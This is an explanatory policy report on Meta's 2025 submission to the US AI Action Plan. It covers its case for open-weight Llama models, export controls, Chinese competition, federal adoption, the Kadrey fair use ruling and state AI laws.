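# Meta's 2025 submission to the US AI Action Plan and its case for open-weight models

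## The White House request and Meta's reply

In March 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, sent the White House its recommendations for a national plan on artificial intelligence (AI). The Trump administration had asked the public for ideas, and more than ten thousand people and organisations answered. Meta spent most of its answer defending the practice of letting anyone download the AI models a company has trained. It argued that such releases were the foundation of American leadership in AI and that restricting them would give China the lead. Meta had a direct interest because it had released its own Llama language models this way since 2023. A rule against release would have hurt it more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which sold access to their models but did not release them.

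### Downloadable models and the name "open source"

A language model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, the developer has the model predict text, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The weights store what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model.

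The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. People use the model through a website or a programming interface, and it runs on machines that the developer or a partner controls. The developer can watch for abuse, refuse customers, or change the model overnight. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* classes Llama as open-weight, unlike ChatGPT and Claude. A hospital that downloads such a model can run it on its own computers, so that no patient's record leaves the building. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the hospital's own material. Some developers of closed models offer fine-tuning too, but only through their own service. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, stressed the independence that open models give users (CDT, 2024), in contrast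 to closed models, whose users need the developer's permission, pay the developer or rely on it.

The developer gives up control in exchange, as Meta (2024) acknowledged in a filing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. Meta wrote that a skilled developer who has a model's code and weights may be able to remove its built-in safeguards, and that Meta cannot send out a patch as a software maker would. When the NTIA asked whether anyone could regain control of weights already in circulation, Meta replied that it knew of no technical means that "determined, well-resourced, and capable actors" could not overcome.

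Meta calls its downloadable models "open source AI", but its use of the term is disputed. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the standard definition of open source software, under which a licence may not exclude any field of use. Llama's licence excludes some, because users must accept a policy that forbids unlawful activity and intentional deception, among other things. According to *America crafts an AI action plan*, a column by the journalist Casey Newton in the newsletter Platformer, the OSI holds that these restrictions disqualify Llama from the term. Meta also does not release its training data, a decision it defended to the NTIA on privacy grounds. In the same filing, it conceded that "open source" has a specific meaning for traditional software and that "this meaning is less clear when applied to AI systems".

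The label matters because Meta's case relies on the record of open source software, where outsiders read the code, find flaws and fix them. Someone who downloads Llama can test and retrain the model, but cannot tell from the weights why it behaves as it does or what Meta trained it on. The analogy is therefore stronger for cost and independence than for inspection. The OSI also answered the White House request, urging the government to "include Open Source AI as a foundation" of its plan (Open Source Initiative, *OSI and Apereo Foundation Respond to White House on AI Action Plan*), but it and Meta were using the same term to recommend different things. Usage has since moved towards the narrower term "open weight". In July 2026 Meta joined Microsoft, Nvidia, the Linux Foundation and others in signing *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a public letter defending "open weight AI".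 By then Llama was no longer Meta's leading line. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company was building its assistant on a newer family, Muse, whose larger model, Muse Spark, is proprietary.

### Meta's case before the request

Meta had made much of the same argument a year earlier in a 48-page filing to the NTIA. In early 2024 the agency was preparing a report for President Biden on powerful models with widely available weights. Meta warned that if the United States restricted release, other countries would be eager to fill the vacuum, with no guarantee that their models would reflect American values. It cited a precedent from the early web, when the government put export controls on some kinds of browser encryption and later rolled many of them back.

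The rest of the filing is much more guarded than this warning. "Not necessarily every model should be open sourced," Meta wrote, and it described models it had held back. It published a demonstration and a research paper for Audiobox, a model that generates sound, but gave only a small group of researchers access to the model because people might use it to impersonate voices. It did not release a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. Meta also wrote that, given the cost of training, releasing a model might make no business sense at first, or ever.

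Meta asked the NTIA to consider the "marginal risk" of releasing an open model, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with older technology or closed models. Its example was phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant malicious software. Criminals wrote such messages long before language models existed, and the harm comes only when a recipient acts on one, so Meta argued that stronger login procedures would protect people better than limits on access to models. The example suits the argument because phishing is already cheap and common. The comparison would be harder to make for a task that few people can now do.

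Meta also said that more than 350 people had tried to provoke Llama 2, its current model at the time, into harmful answers, and that it had run specific tests on whether the model could help someone make weapons. It wanted common federal standards for such tests but thought it was too early to make any particular test compulsory. It recommended that Washington fund the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body for evaluating models, and speed up its work. The NTIA's report, published later in 2024, was close to Meta's position. Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) quotes a statement by Alan Davidson, the head of the agency, who said that the report recognised the importance of open systems and called for more active monitoring of the risks from the largest models.

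By the end of that year the company was putting national security first. On November 4, 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that it was making Llama available to American agencies working on defence and to their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) listed fourteen partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was adapting it to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg predicted that the world would settle on a single open standard for AI models, as it had with Linux and Android. He wrote that this would happen "whether the United States engages or not" and that the question was whose standard it would be.

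Three days before Meta's announcement, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers, some of them affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had used a Llama model for military purposes. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the report in support of the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could in effect have barred American developers from releasing weights. Fortune (2024) called it unlikely that Meta had assembled so many partnerships in a couple of days, but described the announcement as a response to reactions like McCaul's.

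On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps in writing before it answers. DeepSeek reported results close to those of o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model, in mathematics and programming. It published the weights under the MIT licence, a standard open source licence with far fewer conditions than Llama's. In March 2024, Meta could cite little more than Chinese developers' own claims that their models matched or beat American ones on some benchmarks. After R1's release, anyone could download a Chinese model and test it against the best American ones. R1 also weakened the assumption, behind proposals such as the ENFORCE Act, that China depended on American companies for access to strong open models.

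Newton observed in Platformer that OpenAI and Meta were both using DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before anyone had heard of it. Meta's 2024 filing supports his point about Meta. R1 did strengthen Meta's warning about a vacuum, but its implications for policy were much less clear, since each company drew the lesson that suited it. OpenAI cited Chinese competition as a reason to let developers train on copyrighted work. Anthropic reported that R1 had answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner clearly meant harm, and concluded that the government needed to be able to test such models quickly.

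### The request and its timetable

President Trump took office on the day of R1's release and revoked Biden's main order on AI within hours. On January 23 he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which gave officials 180 days to produce an action plan. The public notice followed on February 6, when the National Science Foundation published its *Request for Information* (2025) in the Federal Register on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Responses were due by March 15. Each person or institution could send one response of at most fifteen pages, and the government reserved the right to reuse the contents without attribution.

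According to the notice, the plan was meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, so respondents knew which arguments would be welcome. Still, the suggested topics ranged widely. They included open source development, export controls and intellectual property, all of which Meta addressed. They also included risks and "technical and safety standards", so a company that wanted to discuss the dangers of releasing weights was explicitly invited to do so.

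On April 24, NITRD, the coordination office for federal research in networking and information technology, posted online the responses it had collected. It counted 10,068 after removing duplicates and irrelevant messages (NITRD, 2025).

### What Meta sent

Meta's text reached the public in stages. On March 17, two days after the deadline, Meyer (2025) compared the proposals of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google in a Fortune article, *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, and remarked that Meta had presumably sent a submission too but, unlike its peers, had not publicised it. Newton obtained the document from the company that week and quoted from it in Platformer. It became public with the other submissions on April 24. The fullest published treatment is *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School working paper that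 cites the submission page by page. This account relies on the quotations in that paper and in Newton's article, and on a trade-press summary in PYMNTS, *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*.

The submission has four main parts, and the first is by far the longest. Meta opened by calling open source AI "the foundation of continued U.S. leadership" and described open models as "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". It argued on the third page that export controls on their weights would "only serve to weaken U.S. interests". It also argued that open models lower prices and let developers build on AI without the computing power needed to train a large model from scratch. In the second part, Meta wanted federal agencies to use open models wherever possible, above all in national security, where an agency can run the model itself and keep control of sensitive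 data. Third, Meta asked the president to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted material is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of a work without its owner's consent. In the last part, on pages 11 and 12, Meta complained about the growing variety of state AI laws, which it said would raise costs and slow innovation.

The submission kept little of the cautious half of Meta's 2024 filing. According to Newton, the word "safety" does not appear in it. This is partly because Washington had changed. Trump had revoked the order under which Meta wanted work on evaluations to continue, and mass dismissals had hit the AI Safety Institute. The fifteen-page limit probably contributed too, although it left enough room for a paragraph on risk.

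Many other respondents shared Meta's general support for openness. IBM argued that outside scrutiny makes open models safer, the French developer Mistral AI asked for support for open source, and OpenAI called the choice between open and closed "a false choice", as Washington Technology reported. Carvão and colleagues examined where Meta stood among all the respondents. They read 45 responses closely, including 16 from large technology companies, Meta among them. They then had a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, sort all 10,068 responses by type of sender and by outlook. Each response could receive two outlook labels from a list of six: accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk. The model discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Of the remaining 9,583, the researchers counted 16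 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society", which included private individuals, universities, trade associations and companies outside technology.

The machine sorting deserves only moderate trust. In a preliminary comparison, labels from Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo matched for about 99% of sender types but only about 85% of outlooks, and a match between two models using the same definitions is weak evidence that the labels are right. The researchers also instructed Gemini to class as a national security hawk any comment that stressed American leadership in international competition. The White House had asked how to preserve American dominance, so a respondent could earn that label by answering in the question's own terms. The ten thousand respondents were volunteers, so they are not the "representative snapshot" of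 American opinion that the researchers describe.

Meta's classification depends less on the software, because its submission was among the 45 that the researchers read themselves. They discuss Meta under three of their six headings, as an accelerationist for its hostility to state regulation, an open AI innovator for its defence of downloadable weights, and a national security hawk for its concern with China. The national security hawks disagreed about openness. On the researchers' reading, Anthropic and Amazon regarded the free spread of model weights as a danger to national security, whereas Meta wanted the government to help export open models so that the rest of the world would build on American technology.

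## The argument that export controls would hand China the lead

Meta argues that developers around the world will build on some country's open models, and that those models carry their makers' values and give their makers a commercial advantage. In the passage Newton quoted in Platformer, Meta wrote that export controls "would take the U.S. out of that race" and that Chinese companies like DeepSeek would then set the standard, "embedding authoritarian values in the global tech ecosystem". Carvão and colleagues quote Meta's conclusion that controls would "only serve to weaken U.S. interests".

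An export control requires a government licence before a good or technology can be exported to certain countries. A manufacturer can apply for a licence for each shipment, but a developer who posts weights publicly cannot do the same for each download, because anyone in any country can download them. According to an article in Just Security on blanket export bans, controls on open models would force developers to verify their users, which would defeat the purpose of open access. Meta was therefore right that a control covering a particular model would in practice prohibit its open release. How much that would matter depends on which models the control covered.

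### The controls in prospect

When Meta made its submission, the United States already had an export control on model weights, but it exempted open-weight models like Llama. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had issued the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, in President Biden's last week in office. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also contained the first export controls on AI models, which The National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) explains. A company needed a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had taken 10^26 or more mathematical operations. The bureau would presume approval for exports to 17 partner countries, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, and denial for exports anywhere else.

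The rule did not cover published weights because American export regulations do not cover published technology. Its conditions for foreign data centres also ended with a clause, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), under which nothing in them should "prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

The rule had little effect on Meta's releases. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama available in March 2025, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the total is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is 38% of the threshold. Under the new control, Meta could have sent these weights abroad without a licence even if it had kept them secret. Because it had published them, they would have been exempt at any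 size.

The exemption also covered private models built on public ones. According to the National Law Review, a company lost it only if its additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. If that model was Llama 3.1 405B, a quarter was about 0.95 × 10^25, so the fixed figure applied. A company that exceeded it still needed a licence only if its model's total training reached 10^26 operations. A company starting from Llama would have had to add about 6.2 × 10^25, more than one and a half times the original training.

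The threshold for closed models also rose with the largest published model. If someone had published a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, closed models below that figure would no longer have needed a licence. A very large release from Meta would have loosened the controls on its closed competitors. The provision makes sense if the aim is to keep capabilities from rivals, since restricting a closed model does little when an equally capable one is free to download.

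The Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply. On May 13, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that enforcement staff would not apply the rule and that a formal repeal would follow. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a regulation of November 19, 2026 repealed most of the rule, including its control on model weights. No American export control on open weights applied at any point between the submission and December 2026.

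Export controls on open models were more likely to come from Congress. The ENFORCE Act, introduced in May 2024, would have given the Commerce Department explicit authority to control exports of AI systems and removed legal obstacles to controlling open models, though it would not itself have banned Llama. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it that month, but the full House never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Later that month, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a broader bill to ban importing AI technology from China or exporting it there. Press coverage focused on the possibility that Americans could go to prison for downloading DeepSeek, but the export ban might also have applied to an American company that posted weights where people in China could download them.

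Some respondents to the White House wanted controls too. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, asked for export controls on advanced models (Van Beek, 2025). Carvão and colleagues read Anthropic as favouring formal restrictions on powerful models outside allied countries. Under the Biden administration, the NTIA had also left the possibility open, advising the government to collect evidence on open models, including how far they lagged behind closed ones, and to change its approach if the risks crossed specified thresholds. So Meta was arguing against a policy that had some support, although the government had just declined to adopt it.

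The government did later restrict individual models, but they were closed. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. It could do so only because it had not published the weights. The episode supports Meta's view that a control on open models has to operate before release, when it burdens legitimate users most.

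### Whose models developers build on

Clegg had likened the coming standard for open models to Linux and Android. Open models are likely to be widely used. An article in Just Security on American and Chinese technological power pointed out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a leading model from scratch, and that many cannot afford to depend entirely on closed ones. They will adapt open models to their own languages and laws.

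By 2025 many of those models were Chinese. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models accounted for about 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, while American models accounted for 15.8%. Stanford University's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reported that Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, overtook Llama that September as the most downloaded family of language models on the site. It also reported that 63% of the new derivative models (altered versions of existing ones) uploaded that month had Chinese origins.

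These figures are rough measures of influence. An automated test may download the same file thousands of times, while a bank may download it once and serve millions of customers. Counts of derivatives are closer to what Meta meant by building on a model, but they give a hobbyist's experiment the same weight as a national health service's system. Still, downloads, derivatives and capability all moved towards China. By the summer after R1's release, VentureBeat wrote of China's "recent leadership" in open models. In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, though they were some months behind the strongest closed American ones.

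Llama was the usual starting point for open development in 2024 but had lost that position by the autumn of 2025. The speed of that change weakens the comparison with Android. An Android app will not run on a rival system without substantial work, so users and developers tend to stay. A developer who moves from Llama to Qwen has to repeat the fine-tuning and the tests, but can often keep the rest of the product because common software runs both models. Leadership in open models therefore seems less secure than ownership of a standard, and a company has to keep earning it. This makes Meta's warning less alarming, since a country that falls behind can recover, but it also means American companies could not have secured a permanent lead by releasing early.

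### Values and commercial advantage

Meta had told the NTIA in 2024 that the United States could embed its values by getting developers in other countries to build on American technology. This would work only if a model's origin affects the products people build on it.

A model's answers can reflect its origin. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested for comparison. The center is part of a government that wanted American models to win, and what counts as "misleading" is partly a matter of judgement, but it is hard to explain a fourfold difference by those factors alone.

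Developers can change such answers. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 trained further to answer questions the original avoided. Its staff identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, collected prompts on them and fine-tuned the model on factual answers. Perplexity reported that the model's reasoning scores hardly changed. The work required some money, expertise and, above all, a developer who knew what to look for. The problem rarely arises for a company that uses a Chinese model to sort invoices, but a small company that builds a history tutor on the same model may never check its answers about Tiananmen Square.

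The evidence supports a weaker claim than Meta's. The defaults set by a model's makers are likely to persist where nobody has a reason to change them, which could matter a great deal in education, news and search. But the evidence falls well short of showing that a country exports its political system when it exports a model.

The commercial advantage is also less direct than Meta suggested. DeepSeek's MIT licence lets competitors use R1 for free, though a company may still benefit when outsiders improve its model or buy its other products. The lower prices that Meta promised mainly benefit users, in any country.

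### Llama in Chinese military research

The strongest counter-example to Meta's account of values involved its own model. On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported on a paper by six researchers, some of them from institutions under the Chinese military's main research academy. They had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion weights to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Their material included only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a tiny amount compared with what Meta had used to train the original. According to GZERO Media, the researchers wrote that the tool could later be used for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Reuters did not establish that the Chinese military had ever put it into service.

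Llama's terms of use prohibited military applications and espionage. Meta told Reuters that the researchers had broken those terms and that it had taken action, which it did not specify. It also said that the role of a "single, and outdated" version of an American open model was irrelevant because China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further, saying that Chinese researchers were already strong and "don't really need our open-source LLMs" (large language models), as quoted in *Meta, AI, and the US Military* (Arnold, 2024).

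These replies are somewhat persuasive. Fortune noted that the model was at least a year old, and it was far from the best available. R1's release two months later supported LeCun's reply. ChatBIT is therefore weak evidence that Llama gave the Chinese military something it could not have obtained otherwise.

ChatBIT is better evidence about values. Any American values that Llama carried did not stop researchers from turning it into a tool for the Chinese military. Neither did the prohibition in its licence, and Meta had no means of recalling the weights. Open-weight models are easy to adapt, which let Perplexity remove Chinese censorship from R1 and let these researchers put Llama to military use. Meta also counted it as an American success when foreigners built on American models, as the ChatBIT researchers did. A company that publishes its weights to win over Brazilian developers also supplies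 Chinese ones.

Newton criticised Meta in Platformer for leaving the episode out of the submission, and asked sarcastically whether the democratic values embedded in Llama would serve as a "bulwark" against China's plans. He disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic, a competitor that favoured tighter controls. The criticism is still fair, because Meta already had a public answer to the Reuters report and, as a company asking the government not to control its exports, had good reason to include it.

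### What a control would remove

Meta had a stronger case when it said that American controls would leave Chinese models available. The US government cannot remove a Chinese model from the internet, though it can discourage Americans from using one. Tech Policy Press reported that in 2026 some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. They wanted to retaliate for alleged distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had neither put the developers on its trade blacklist nor imposed a general ban. Developers in Jakarta or Nairobi could still have used Qwen even under a complete American ban.

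The government has more influence over the chips on which Chinese companies train their models. Morrison Foerster recounts that it has restricted their sale since October 2022. The regulation of November 2026 extended the restrictions to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Khawam argued that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if officials apply them at the right points in the supply chain. The government can therefore slow Chinese developers without restricting American releases, which supports Meta's view that controls on weights are the wrong instrument but also means that the contest does not depend on American openness alone.

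Whether a control would weaken American interests depends largely on how the American model compares with the best Chinese one. If Alibaba already offers an equally good model, stopping an American company from publishing its own reduces American influence somewhat and denies China almost nothing. Meta's argument is strong in that case, and it became stronger as Chinese models improved. It is much weaker for an American model that is clearly ahead. By late 2026 the best closed American models were some months ahead of anything a Chinese developer had released, and publishing their weights would have given that advantage away. Zhou describes Anthropic's complaint in October 2026 that outsiders were trying to distil its Claude models on an industrial scale, which suggests that the advantage was valuable. LeCun's claim that Chinese researchers did not need American models was more plausible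 for Llama in 2024 than for the leading closed models two years later.

Chinese developers took the lead in open models while American companies were free to publish almost anything. Export controls cannot have caused this, and freedom to publish was evidently not enough to prevent it. A commentary in Lawfare rejected both the belief that the United States can stay ahead by denying its models to rivals and the belief that any restraint at home gives China the lead. Events in 2025 and 2026 cannot settle what controls would have done, but controls would probably have widened China's lead in open models by removing some of the few competitive American releases. The more immediate cause of that lead was that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose to keep their strongest models closed, as Meta later did. A government that wanted American open models to lead would also have had to give companies a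 reason to release them.

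## What Meta asked the government to do, and what followed

On July 23, 2025, the White House published its Action Plan, praising open models and promising them a little practical help. Meta had asked for more specific action. It opposed export controls on open weights and wanted the government to help export open models, use them in federal agencies, and deal with the growing variety of state AI laws. It also wanted the president to declare that training AI is fair use.

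These requests required different legal powers. The president can largely decide what software federal agencies use and which exports they promote. But the courts decide what copyright law means, and the president cannot set aside a state's laws without authority from Congress.

| Meta's request | Outcome by December 2026 | Key date |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies should use open models | The General Services Administration made Llama easier for agencies to adopt | September 22, 2025 |
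| The government should promote exports of open models | A programme to export American AI in general | July 23, 2025 |
| The president should declare training fair use | The White House left the question to the courts, where Meta won one case on narrow grounds | June 25, 2025 |
| The government should end the variety of state AI rules | An executive order and lawsuits against state laws, but no federal statute | December 11, 2025 |

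### The Action Plan and its other supporters

The White House reasoned about open models much as Meta had. It wanted "leading open models founded on American values" (quoted in FedScoop, 2025) and saw "geostrategic" value in them because they could become global standards. *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) also argued that many businesses and governments hold sensitive data that they cannot send to the developer of a closed model. The Plan left each developer free to decide whether to release its weights. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the support for open models unexpected, since some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from American openness. Joel Kaplan, Clegg's successor at Meta, praised the Plan on television the day after its release (Fox Business, *America 'going to win' AI race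 against China, Trump declares*).

The White House proposed two modest practical measures. It wanted to give start-ups and academics better access to computing power, partly through the National AI Research Resource, which provides researchers with computers and data. It also wanted the NTIA to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models. Neither measure gave a company like Meta much reason to publish an expensive model.

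Other respondents had also asked for the research programme. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and universities, wanted the government to formalise it, and Carvão and colleagues found similar support from Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce. Open models in general had wider support, including from Hugging Face (2025), IBM and Ai2, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Stanford HAI warned in a joint response with two other Stanford groups that restrictions would weaken American competitiveness without much hindering foreign adversaries. The internet company Cloudflare wanted the government to permit the free transfer of open models worldwide.

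The White House could therefore have written the same passage without Meta's submission. The AI Alliance's position is weaker evidence for this than the others', because Meta and IBM founded it. Some supporters also wanted things that Meta did not stress. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, supported American open source AI and asked for fast national security testing of models (IFP, 2025). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted agencies to favour free and open source tools so that outsiders could evaluate them, and to consult the public before adopting any AI for important decisions about people (EFF).

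Meta's request for help with exports had a similar result. On the day he released the Plan, Trump signed an order for a programme to export packages of American AI, including chips, models and applications. The models can be open or closed. The programme therefore serves Meta's aim of spreading American technology, but it doesn't favour open models, which Meta considers the best way to do so.

### Federal use of open models

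Meta wanted agencies to use open models, especially for national security and logistics. Its main reason, given on page 4 of the submission, was the "secure processing of sensitive data". An agency can run Llama on its own server, even one disconnected from the internet, so it does not have to send its documents to a supplier.

This is a real advantage, although the agency then has to secure the server itself. Microsoft and Amazon, however, told the White House that they offered AI through classified clouds, which are data centres reserved for secret government work. An agency that uses a closed supplier's classified cloud still depends on that supplier, but does not have to put secret documents on an ordinary commercial service.

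Meta's other reason, on page 6, was that openness "drives down prices". Once a developer publishes weights, any hosting company can offer the same model, and the hosts have to compete. An agency also pays no licence fee, though it still pays for computers, staff and testing. In 2025 the saving was smaller than it looked, because OpenAI and Anthropic offered agencies their services for $1 for the first year. But those companies can raise their introductory prices, whereas Meta cannot start charging for a model an agency has already downloaded.

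The administration needed no new law to act on this request. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the whole government, added Llama to its OneGov programme on September 22, 2025 (GSA, 2025). OneGov normally negotiates one agreement for all agencies, but Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) explained that Llama needed no negotiation because it was already free. GSA instead checked that the models met federal requirements and arranged consistent access to them. It did not announce that any agency had committed to using them. GSA's announcement and Meta's share whole phrases about cost and control of data, so GSA's praise is weak evidence that it had tested those claims.

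Agencies could use Llama before the arrangement, and at least one did. Associates of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, used Llama 2 to sort federal workers' replies to a January 2025 email offering them deferred resignation, according to a WIRED report reproduced in beSpacific's *DOGE Used a Meta AI Model to Review Emails From Federal Workers*. Mezha's *DOGE used Meta AI instead of Grok to analyze government officials' letters* reports that they ran the model locally and sent no data over the internet. Meta had described this kind of control over data, although the task was simple and the model was out of date.

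There is little evidence of wider use. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 3,611 uses in that year's federal inventory. Microsoft's Copilot accounted for 102 of them and Anthropic's Claude for 25, but the article has no figure for Llama. Agencies may still have used it, since the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which are among the users Meta most wanted, do not have to report. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) also cautions that agencies fill in the inventory inconsistently and that most entries do not explain how the system was developed. Even the inventory's growth since 2024 is uncertain, with Government Executive putting it at 105% and Brookings at 69%.

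Brookings also found a practical obstacle to Meta's proposal. An agency can run its own model only if it employs people who know how, and between the start of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the government advertised just 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed systems for which agencies gave details. In practice, a contractor would often run Llama for the agency, so the agency would still depend on an outside company, but it could switch contractors and keep the model.

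A dispute over Claude made this independence from suppliers more valuable. Government Executive reports that Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the administration then ordered agencies to stop using the company's software. A company that has published its model's weights can object to such uses under its licence, but it cannot switch the model off. This is a strong argument for open models from the Pentagon's point of view, but an argument against them for anyone who shares Anthropic's objections, because a supplier's refusal is one of the few outside checks on how an agency uses AI.

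### Fair use

Meta asked Trump to declare by executive order that training AI on copyrighted material is fair use. It needed that argument to defend itself against Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and other authors, who had been suing it since 2023 for training Llama on copies of their books, which it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

Under the Copyright Act, a judge deciding a fair use defence weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work. The result depends on the facts, so training on one set of works may be fair while training on another is not. Meta wanted the president to replace this test with a general answer, which only Congress can do. An executive order binds federal agencies, but it does not bind judges or prevent an author from suing a company. Trump could have told the Justice Department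 to support Meta in court. Judges might have found the department's arguments persuasive, but they would not have had to defer to them.

Artists objected to the idea as well as the method. Carvão and colleagues describe 463 civil society responses that deeply opposed the direction of AI but made no detailed recommendations. A dominant theme was that AI companies had stolen creative work. In March 2025, more than 400 people in film, television and music, including Ben Stiller and Paul McCartney, wrote to OSTP to oppose similar requests from OpenAI and Google. They did not single out Meta, whose submission was not yet public.

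Publishers tend to object more narrowly that developers can buy licences and that a general right to train would destroy this market. Sag (2025), in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, replied that licences cannot cover training on the scale of Llama 3, which learned from more than 15 trillion tokens. He added that strict rules would move training to other countries while Americans kept using the resulting models. His point about licences is convincing for the open web, where a developer would have to deal with millions of owners, but less convincing for books, because a few large publishers control many of the rights.

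The White House did not grant Meta's request in the Plan. The advocacy group Public Knowledge noted in *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* that Trump had defended the right to read and learn in his speech that evening, but that the Plan did not address copyright. The administration later took a side, but in a White House text, apparently the legislative framework of March 2026, it acknowledged arguments against its position and supported letting the courts decide. The blogger treeofwoe pointed out in *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* that a federal judge could ignore the administration's opinion.

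By then Meta had won its own case, *Kadrey v. Meta*. On June 25, 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that training Llama on the authors' books was fair use. The decision depended on whether the training harmed the market for the books. The authors argued that Llama could reproduce their text, but tests had never extracted more than about 50 words from any of their books. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria called this circular, because they would be entitled to such fees only if the training was not fair use.

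Chhabria thought a third argument was much stronger. A model trained on books can produce huge numbers of competing books and so reduce sales of the originals, even if it copies none of their sentences. He wrote that this kind of harm would often defeat a fair use defence, but these authors had offered no real evidence of it. He stressed that he was not declaring Meta's training lawful in general. He also rejected the warning that rulings against AI companies would stop the technology, since companies that expected to earn billions from it could find a way to pay authors. Meta's request to the president rested on a similar warning.

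Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup of the same court had reached a different view in a case against Anthropic. He considered training on books highly transformative, and he compared the competition that worried Chhabria to competition from schoolchildren who are taught to write well. But he held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion. In February 2025 a judge in Delaware had rejected a fair use defence by Ross Intelligence, which had trained a competing search tool on legal summaries published by Thomson Reuters.

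None of these decisions binds judges in other cases. They gave Meta a victory but not the certainty it had sought. Chhabria practically told future plaintiffs what evidence to bring, and the Anthropic settlement suggests that where a company gets its copies can cost it more than training on them.

### State AI laws

On pages 11 and 12 of the submission, Meta warned that differing state laws were creating an "unworkable regulatory environment". Carvão and colleagues read this as a call for federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. OpenAI, Google and several venture capital firms made the same request. Differing rules cost any national company money, and they are a particular problem for the developer of an open model, who cannot control which state it is run in. But many state rules concern what an employer or lender does with AI, and those mainly burden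 the businesses that use a model.

Civil-society groups generally wanted the states to keep regulating AI. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights described people who had lost loans, jobs or housing, or been wrongly arrested, because of faulty AI systems. The Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed out that state legislatures had begun to address these fairness questions. The groups' case was strong because Congress had passed no general AI law, so preemption would remove the states' protections without replacing them.

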